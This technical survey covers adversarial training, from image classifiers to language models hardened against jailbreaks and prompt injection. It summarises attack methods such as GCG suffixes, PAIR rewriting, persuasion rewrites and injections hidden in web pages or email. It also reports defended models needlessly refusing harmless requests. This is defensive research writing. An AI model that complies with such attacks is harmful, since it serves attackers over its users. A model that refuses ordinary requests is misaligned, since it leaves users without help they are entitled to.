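*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a classification problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, also +1 or −1, that matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak features, each Gaussian with a mean of $\eta$ times the label and standard deviation 1.

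Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time, but their average has the right sign 99.87% of the time. A classifier therefore has to use them to exceed 95% accuracy. An l-infinity adversary with a radius of 0.06 can shift every weak feature away from the label by that amount, which changes their mean from 0.03 to −0.03. Their average then has the right sign only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature hardly changes, so a classifier that uses it alone is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

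Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the strong feature is right with probability $p$, any classifier with a clean accuracy of $1-\delta$ has

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, a clean accuracy of 99% allows at most 19% robust accuracy, and 96% allows at most 76%.

To see why, suppose a classifier is 99% accurate. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs, so the classifier can misclassify at most a fifth of those. On the rest, it must follow the weak features rather than the strong one. When an attack makes the weak features point to the wrong label on an input whose strong feature is correct, that input looks exactly like one where only the strong feature is wrong. The classifier follows the weak features again, so it correctly classifies at most a fifth of these attacked inputs, or 19% of all inputs. More training data can't raise this limit, because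 it holds even for a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that the classes overlap in this example but not in real image data. They measured the l-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. The smallest distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.21, almost seven times the usual attack radius of 0.031. The smallest distance on SVHN was about three times the radius, excluding three faulty images.

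They then prove that if all possible images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands every change up to size $r$. This classifier picks the class that contains the nearest possible image. After such a change, an image is within $r$ of its own class and at least $r$ away from every other class.

The proof is sound, but the measurements are weak evidence that its condition holds. The condition covers every image that could occur, while a data set is a finite sample in a space with thousands of dimensions, where points are nearly always far apart. The example of Tsipras and colleagues has a provable trade-off, yet it would pass the same test. Among 50,000 inputs drawn from it, any two with different labels would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, over 60 times the attack radius. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements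 don't establish perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution.

In their experiments, an adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images correctly and about 93% of the attacked ones. On test images, it classified 83.5% of the clean images correctly and 43.5% of the attacked ones. The network was therefore flexible enough to be both accurate and robust on images it had seen, but it generalised poorly to new ones. Adding dropout raised the accuracy of a TRADES network under 10-step PGD from 48.6% to 52.3% without lowering its clean accuracy. With plain adversarial training, dropout improved only clean accuracy.

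### What better objectives have recovered

New training objectives have narrowed the gap only slightly. Wang and colleagues built their Robust Alignment method, which uses smaller perturbations for images near the decision boundary, on top of ReBAT, a strong method from 2023. They compared it with several others, including RPAT from 2025, on a PreActResNet-18 (a ResNet-18 variant) at a radius of 8/255:

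| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | AutoAttack | CIFAR-100: clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | 83.50% | 49.89% | 57.26% | 25.83% |
| ReBAT (2023) | 82.09% | 50.72% | 56.13% | 27.60% |
| RPAT (2025) | 82.27% | 50.75% | 56.43% | 27.63% |
| Robust Alignment (2026) | 82.76% | 51.65% | 56.92% | 28.08% |

Robust Alignment beats both recent methods in every column, but by less than a point. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy is 0.7 points lower than that of PGD training with averaged weights, and its robustness is 1.8 points higher. An ordinary ResNet-18 reaches about 95% on clean images, about 12 points more than Robust Alignment.

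### Counting passes

Most of the computation in training goes into forward and backward passes through the network. The table counts the passes needed for one weight update. The last column divides training times from experiments described earlier by the time for ordinary training in the same experiment:

| Training | Forward passes | Backward passes | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation, one copy | 1 | 1 | 1× |
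| Gradient penalty | 1 | 2, the second one longer | 2.5× |
| PGD with $k$ steps | $k+1$ | $k+1$ | 3.9× for $k=3$, 10× for $k=10$ |
| CVaR with $n$ noisy copies | $n$ | $n$ | 20× for $n=20$ |

BETA, with its separate search for each wrong class, needs about 91 passes in each direction with ten classes and ten steps.

An attack step takes less computation than an ordinary update because it needs the derivative with respect to the image but not the weights, which saves roughly half of the backward pass. If a forward pass counts as one unit, an ordinary update takes about three units and an attack step about two. Ten attack steps and a final update on both the clean and the attacked image, as in TRADES, take about 26 units, or almost nine ordinary updates. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) also puts the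 computation for such an update at nine times that of an ordinary one.

Noisy copies don't depend on each other, so a graphics card with enough memory can process them all at once. This is one advantage over PGD steps, which must run one after another.

### Saving passes

Free adversarial training, from 2019, uses a single backward pass to compute the derivatives for both the image and the weights. It trains on each batch several times in a row, updating the weights and the perturbation together each time, and goes through the data fewer times to compensate. With eight repeats per batch, ten epochs take as many passes as 80 epochs of ordinary training, while 80 epochs of 7-step PGD training would take eight times as many. The drawback is that each perturbation is computed using weights that have since changed.

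Fast adversarial training, introduced in 2020, uses one FGSM step from a random starting point, so each update needs two forward and two backward passes. It also shortens the training schedule. Like other single-step methods, it risks a sudden collapse in robustness.

On RobustBench, a Wide ResNet trained with free adversarial training has 41.47% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 44.04% for the network of the same architecture that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD. Fast adversarial training reached 43.21% with a smaller network. Saving computation in these ways reduced robustness only slightly by the standards of the time, though the best networks now score about 30 points higher.

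*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes AdvXL, a method that saves computation when training larger networks. AdvXL first trains on images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels with a single PGD step, then briefly on full-size images with three steps. In the paper's ImageNet tests with a mid-sized vision transformer (an image network built on attention), the first stage lasted 200 epochs and the second 20. Halving an image's width and height cuts the computation for each pass to a quarter. By the pass count above, the whole schedule takes about a fifth of the computation of three-step training on full-size images throughout.

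Without the short final stage, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 39.3% instead of 52.5%. Using three steps in the first stage as well doubled the computation for that stage and didn't improve robustness. Keeping the images at full size in the first stage would have added 2.0 points of robust accuracy and 2.5 of clean accuracy.

### Why robustness needs more data

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that training a robust classifier can require far more examples than training an accurate one. In their model, the inputs in each of two classes follow a Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions. For suitable noise levels, one training example is enough for high accuracy on clean inputs, but every learning algorithm needs on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to produce a classifier that is robust to l-infinity attacks.

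Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a mean of +1 or −1 depending on the class and a standard deviation of 5. A simple linear classifier multiplies each training input by its label and uses the average as its weights. With one training example, the weights are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels across the 10,000 features and clean accuracy is above 99.9%. An adversary with an l-infinity radius of 0.5 can reduce the classifier's margin by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights. The noise doesn't cancel in that sum, so robust accuracy is close to zero. With five examples, robust accuracy is a little over one half, and with ten it is above 99%.

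The extra examples don't need labels, because a classifier that is accurate on clean inputs can label them. Wang and colleagues prove that in the same Gaussian model, on the order of $\sqrt d$ unlabelled examples can close the gap. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses the amount of training data, drawing mainly on results for networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Like Yang and colleagues, it identifies generalisation as the main difficulty.

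### Training on generated images

To get more training images for CIFAR-10, researchers now generate them with diffusion models. RobustBench lists several versions of one large network, WideResNet-70-16, which show how much this helps:

| Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million generated (2021) | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated (2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
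| 50 million from a better diffusion model (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Both kinds of accuracy rose, and by much more than they have with new objectives. Image quality evidently matters as well as quantity, since 50 million better images helped more than 100 million earlier ones. The training recipes also changed between these results, so not all of the gain comes from the data.

Wu, Song and colleagues isolate the effect of the data in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2025) by training the same vision transformer with different shares of generated images, drawn from a set of 50 million. With only the original images, it had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD. When nine tenths of the images were generated, the figures were 94.4% and 73.8%. Training on generated images alone did almost as well, although the diffusion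 model that produced them had learned from CIFAR-10. The generated images therefore add no new photographs, but they seem to fill the gaps between existing ones well enough to stop the network from memorising its training set.

Lowering $\beta$ in TRADES usually raises clean accuracy and lowers robustness, but with this much data the trade-off nearly disappeared over part of the range of $\beta$. When Wu and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 5 to 2, clean accuracy rose from 93.39% to 95.21% and accuracy under AutoAttack rose slightly, from 70.98% to 71.22%.

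### The best results so far

The highest AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 that has held up appears to be 74.97%, which Wu and colleagues reported in 2025 for a large vision transformer with 95.76% clean accuracy. They trained it for 10,000 epochs with 10-step TRADES on a mix of original and generated images. If an epoch is 50,000 images, as is usual for CIFAR-10, their reported training speed implies about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. A smaller transformer, with a third as many parameters as WideResNet-70-16, reached 71.31% after 2,000 epochs, slightly above the WideResNet's 70.69%.

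RobustBench doesn't list these transformers. Its top entry is a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. They trained it on 500 million images, counting repeats, including 300 million distinct generated images. A modified version of this network, MeanSparse, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under an adaptive attack, so the modification seems to have hindered AutoAttack without making the network more robust.

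The highest robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 appears to be 71.0%, which AdvXL reached in 2024. That network has a billion parameters and was trained on DataComp-1B, about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. Since these images have no class labels, it learned to match each attacked image to its caption. The best ImageNet network in Bunzel's comparison, another MeanSparse model, had 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% under AutoAttack, but Bunzel gives no result for it under an adaptive attack. Most of the networks in that comparison were trained only on ImageNet's own 1.3 million images. Such training can still take a lot of computation. According to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), two of the leading designs, Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, were trained for 300 epochs.

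### Is there a ceiling?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far more data and computation could go. They trained Wide ResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted the loss under attack to

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The other letters are constants, and $\beta$ here has nothing to do with TRADES. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow, while $E$ remains however large they get. Both $B$ and $E$ depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

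The formula implies that, with good generated images, extra computation is best used to increase the network and the data set at about the same rate. Earlier record-setting networks were too large for their data. A network less than a third the size of WideResNet-70-16, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost a point higher.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images. Getting close to that level would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues equate to 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics cards. This is a very long extrapolation, because their best network used a little over $10^{21}$ operations, about a billion times fewer, and the formula comes from one family of networks and one training method.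 Better algorithms or architectures could change both the limit and the computation needed to approach it.

To find out what might cause a ceiling, they showed three members of their own team the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. The raters classified about 64% of them correctly on average, 25 percentage points lower than for the same images before the attack. If people got all the other attacked images right, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%.

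Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the class on their label. In 39% of these, most raters made the same wrong choice as the network. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

The match between the predicted ceiling and human accuracy may be partly a coincidence. The attack was designed to fool this network, and attacks on robust networks tend to produce images that also mislead people. People would probably have recognised more of the images if the attack had targeted a less robust network, so human accuracy on the benchmark isn't fixed at 90%.

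The invalid images also weaken the argument that real image classes are far enough apart. On CIFAR-10, no two training images of different classes were closer than 0.21, yet a change of 0.031 turned some images into ones that people saw as a different class. A classifier that always kept the original label would get a perfect robust score on these images but disagree with what people see in them.

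## Do these objectives work for language models?

Most of the training objectives described so far assume that inputs can change by small amounts, as when an attack changes a pixel from 100 to 102. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. There are no intermediate values between tokens, so a small step along the input gradient doesn't produce a different text.

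An attacker who may append 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about $10^{90}$ choices. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the inner maximisation over text as a hard combinatorial problem. Gradients still help a little, because the model first replaces each token with a vector, its embedding, and the loss has a derivative with respect to that vector. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a widely used automated attack, uses this derivative to shortlist token changes, then runs the model on hundreds of candidates to see which works best.

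Training usually avoids this search by perturbing the embeddings themselves, which PGD can do just as it does for pixels. But the perturbed vectors generally match no text. Suppose the radius is 5% of the average embedding's length, a typical setting. If the embeddings of two unrelated words have average length and are roughly perpendicular, they are about 1.4 lengths apart, or 28 times the radius. The perturbation set then contains inputs that nobody can type and leaves out nearly every text an attacker might substitute, so it isn't obvious that training on it should help.

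### Early uses of perturbed embeddings

Researchers first perturbed embeddings to improve accuracy. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) ran PGD on the embeddings and averaged the weight gradients from every search step. This raised the score of BERT-base, a small language model, from 78.3 to 79.4 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. *SMART* (2019) used an adversarial smoothness penalty to reduce overfitting. *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the adversary with random noise, scaled so that its total magnitude stays about the same regardless of text length. Adding this noise during fine-tuning raised the rate at which LLaMA-2-7B's answers beat an older model's from 29.79% to 64.69%. Jain and colleagues attribute the gain to less overfitting. They measured answer quality rather than resistance to attack, and caution that further training of a chat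 model may have weakened its ability to avoid toxic output.

### Continuous adversarial training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. R2D2 (2024), which trains on suffixes that GCG finds, was the first adversarial training method to improve resistance to several kinds of jailbreak. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) kept R2D2's general approach but replaced the suffixes with embedding perturbations. They call this method continuous adversarial training (CAT).

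Each harmful request $x$ comes with a harmful answer $\hat y$ and a refusal $y$. The adversary looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le r\ \text{for every token } i}\ \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta)$$

where $x+\delta$ means the embeddings of $x$ plus the perturbations. The model then trains on

$$\tfrac12\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^*) - \tfrac12\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^*) - \log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

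The first term makes the harmful answer less likely, and the second makes the refusal more likely. The third is the ordinary loss on an everyday request $x_u$ with a good answer $y_u$. Without it, the model could achieve a low loss by refusing everything, much as a constant classifier can have a large certified radius. Training uses seven everyday examples for each harmful one. The first term can fall without limit, so Xhonneux and colleagues stop rewarding reductions beyond a cutoff.

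As in BETA, the perturbation doesn't maximise the training loss, so Danskin's theorem doesn't justify holding the perturbation fixed when differentiating that loss. Xhonneux and colleagues leave a separate search for the refusal term to future work.

The l2 radius for each token is relative to the average length of the model's embeddings, and the search runs for ten steps. The radius was 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B and 0.075 for Zephyr-7B. For two smaller models, Gemma and Phi-3-Mini, the main text gives 0.1 but the appendix lists 0.3 for CAT.

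### How much computation it saves

R2D2 needs 2,570 forward and backward passes to update one adversarial suffix, while CAT needs 20 to find a perturbation. Over a whole training run, R2D2 used 165.6 million passes and CAT used 234,000, about 700 times fewer. Part of this reduction comes from CAT using about a tenth as many adversarial examples. The 299-fold reduction that Xhonneux and colleagues highlight is for CAPO, a variant of CAT.

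The saving in actual computing time is much smaller. *MixAT* (2025) lists 16 hours on eight graphics cards for R2D2 and under seven hours on two for CAT, a roughly tenfold difference in total card time. Nearly all of R2D2's passes are forward passes, which take less time than backward ones, and a graphics card can process many candidate suffixes at once. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) still gives the computation needed to search through text as the reason for perturbing embeddings.

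### Harmful compliance and usefulness

Xhonneux and colleagues tested each model on 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points of a result. In the PAIR attack, another language model repeatedly rewrites the request. The harmless requests ask for everyday things, such as a story, and are phrased as commands, like the harmful ones. MT-Bench scores conversation quality out of 10.

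| Model and training | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 90% | 100% | 6.74 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% | 5.81 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 75% | 87.5% | 100% | 7.28 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 5% | 10% | 99% | 5.51 |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 0% | 60% | 42.5% | 5.74 |
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 25% | 40% | 97.5% | 8.14 |
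| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% | 7.39 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% | 7.53 |

CAT protected every model against suffix attacks, although its training included none. It also made Zephyr much more robust to rewriting attacks, but it did not help Phi-3-Mini against them.

CAPO, which needs no everyday examples, trains the model to favour the refusal over the harmful answer more strongly than the original model did, by a fixed target amount in log-probability. The target was 2 in these experiments, so the odds in favour of the refusal should rise by a factor of about 7. Exceeding the target raises the loss, which discourages the model from drifting towards refusing everything.

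R2D2 scored low on harmless requests because it tended to refuse anything phrased as a command. It tended to answer the same request, even a harmful one, when someone asked politely. The model had partly learned to recognise the grammar of its training examples.

Standard knowledge tests can miss such problems because researchers usually run them without chat formatting. CAT lowered accuracy on one of these tests, MMLU, by at most 3.6 points. When Xhonneux and colleagues added the chat formatting, the original Zephyr refused none of the 5,700 MMLU questions, while the CAT-trained version refused 217 and the R2D2 version refused 308.

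Later tests found much larger losses in how well models answer ordinary requests, so a model can evidently keep most of its knowledge and still become a poor assistant. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) measured how often a model's answers to such requests beat those of an older reference model. After CAT, Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 91.0% to 15.8% and Vicuna-7B's from 76.9% to 36.7%, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell only from 91.1% to 77.1%.

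The perturbations seem to cause the protection. Training Gemma with CAPO's loss cut GCG's success rate by 52.5 points when the training included attacks, but by only 2.5 points without them. Giving the attack an unlimited radius broke every model, as it should if the gradients aren't masked.

Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest that the first measure could replace the second. However, their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a sample of only four models, and all the models were versions of Gemma. The result also covers only attacks that add a suffix to a request, not attacks that rewrite it.

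### Perturbing the inner activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the vectors that pass between a model's layers. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) argues that these activations represent more abstract features than embeddings do, so perturbing them might reach the source of an unwanted behaviour more directly. As in CAT, the perturbations are chosen to make the model produce a particular harmful answer. LAT applies them at four evenly spaced layers, each with its own l2 limit, and only at the token positions of the request.

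On Llama3-8B, they compared plain refusal training with training that also perturbed the embeddings and activations:

| Training | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | MMLU | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.7% | 8.9% | 63.8% | 100% |
| Refusal training | 3.9% | 14.3% | 63.9% | 100% |
| With perturbations | 0.9% | 3.3% | 61.3% | 99.8% |

Refusal training alone produced most of the improvement against GCG, but the improvement against PAIR required the perturbations. Perturbed training took nine times as many passes as refusal training. On Llama2-7B, R2D2 took more than 700 times as many passes as perturbed training, but only about 36 times as many GPU-hours.

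The results may be hard to reproduce. *MixAT* tested seven kinds of attack on the published LAT version of Llama3-8B. For 40.0% of harmful requests, at least one of the seven succeeded. When the researchers retrained the model with the public code, the figure was 67.5%.

### Does the protection carry over to real text?

*MixAT* combines both kinds of perturbation. It first rewrites a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten text. This moves the small perturbation set to a part of the input space that real attacks are more likely to reach. Half the training batches use rewritten requests and half use the originals. The results for Llama3-8B show how differently the two ingredients work:

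| Training | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | At least one attack succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.5% | 67.5% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| CAT | 7.5% | 70.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Rewritten requests only | 52.5% | 22.5% | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| Both, in separate batches | 20.0% | 25.0% | 37.5% | 32.8% |
| MixAT | 22.5% | 2.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 2.5% | 7.5% | 15.0% | 47.6% |

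CAT protected against suffixes but not rewriting, while training on rewritten requests protected against rewriting but not suffixes. Combining the two methods in the same training example worked better than alternating between them. However, MixAT's model refused 60% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test of needless refusals.

Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training examples made training almost eight times slower. Shorter suffixes might reduce this slowdown. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that training on suffixes of one length protects against quadratically longer ones.

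Even after mixed training, a model may comply with a harmful request if it is phrased in a way the training set doesn't contain, such as in the past tense or in another language. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) address this with a diffusion language model, which can generate requests to fit a given answer. For each harmful behaviour, they generate 1,000 requests, keep the 16 that work best on the model they want to protect, and apply CAT to those. They call this distributional adversarial training (DAT).

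They tested it on Llama3-8B with five kinds of attack. Random variation tries many altered copies of a request, and the fill-in attack uses requests from a diffusion model:

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random variation | Fill-in | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
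| Generated requests, no perturbations | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

The fill-in column is strong evidence that robustness around the training requests doesn't extend to other natural wordings. It is weaker evidence for DAT, which trained on requests generated the same way. Without that column, MixAT does slightly better than DAT.

Embedding perturbations and the choice of training requests both still matter. A model trained without the perturbations resisted most fill-in attacks but remained vulnerable to random variation. At equal rates of compliance with harmless requests, a model trained on the 16 most effective requests per behaviour resisted 78% of fill-in attacks, compared with 39% for one trained on the 16 least effective.

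### Why embedding perturbations might help

Fu and Wang offer a theoretical explanation. They study a simplified transformer that learns a linear rule from $N$ examples in its prompt, and an adversary that alters the last $M$ of them by up to $\rho$ each. After training with an embedding radius of $r$, the main term in their upper bound on the error is proportional to

$$\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+r^4}$$

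where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix. A larger radius lowers this term. The effect can be tiny, though. If the smallest singular value is 1, raising $r$ from 0 to 0.05 lowers the term by less than 0.001%. The adversary in the theorem can also change its inputs continuously, so the theorem links two continuous spaces and doesn't explain the step to discrete text.

The formula suggests avoiding very large and very small singular values, so Fu and Wang add a penalty on their variance to CAT. With the penalty, Vicuna's win rate rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, with slightly less protection, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 45.7% to 29.7%. They also cut the weight on the safety loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which could by itself explain the gains in usefulness. Changing the penalty's strength had no consistent effect.

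A gradient penalty on the embeddings is another option. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, such penalties usually take less computation than adversarial training but can give weaker protection against targeted attacks.

The mismatch also affects models that score text, such as those that rank search results. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that neither PGD on embeddings nor training against token swaps reliably protected these models when an attacker inserted new content. Training on inserted content helped most clearly, but it usually gave less protection against token swaps.

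### Training with sampled attacks and rewards

Inserted content is particularly dangerous for AI agents, which browse websites and read email for a user. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a website or email. The attack's success may depend on a long series of actions, such as opening a message and then sending a file, in which case there is no smooth loss to differentiate with respect to the input.

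Reinforcement learning doesn't need one. The model samples a response $y$ to the input $x$, a program or another model gives it a reward $R$, and training makes well-rewarded responses more likely:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

This is the score-function estimator again. Here it gives the derivative with respect to the weights directly, because the weights control the distribution from which the model samples its response. The input can be any text, and the reward can be a yes or no.

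The estimator needs attacks that sometimes succeed. Suppose an agent ignores an injection 99% of the time. In ten attempts, there is about a 90% chance that it ignores all ten and earns the same reward each time. Training methods often subtract the average reward to reduce variance, which leaves no gradient when all the rewards are equal. Finding strong attacks is therefore as important here as in PGD training.

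OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker. The attacker generates an injection, receives the response of a simulated copy of the browser agent, and revises its attempt several times. OpenAI then trains the agent on the resulting attacks, prioritizing those that still work. It gives two reasons for choosing reinforcement learning that apply directly to the problem of discrete text: the attacker's objective isn't continuous, and success comes only after many steps. OpenAI reports no success rates and says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

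Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train the model under attack. For Claude Opus 4.5, it describes placing prompt injections in simulated web pages and rewarding the model for recognising and refusing them. An adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per test environment succeeded in 8.0% of its attacks on Opus 4.5, compared with 13.8% for Sonnet 4.5. Newer safeguards outside the model, including classifiers that scan incoming content, cut these rates to 1.4% and 1.9%. The two models differ in many ways besides this training, so the figures don't show how much the rewards contributed to Opus 4.5's lower rates.

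The same problem affects the results for the later Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 3.7% for the model alone and 0% across 129 browser scenarios with two layers of protective software. Even if no attack succeeded in those scenarios, the same attacker might be able to break up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 without the software, at 0.93%.
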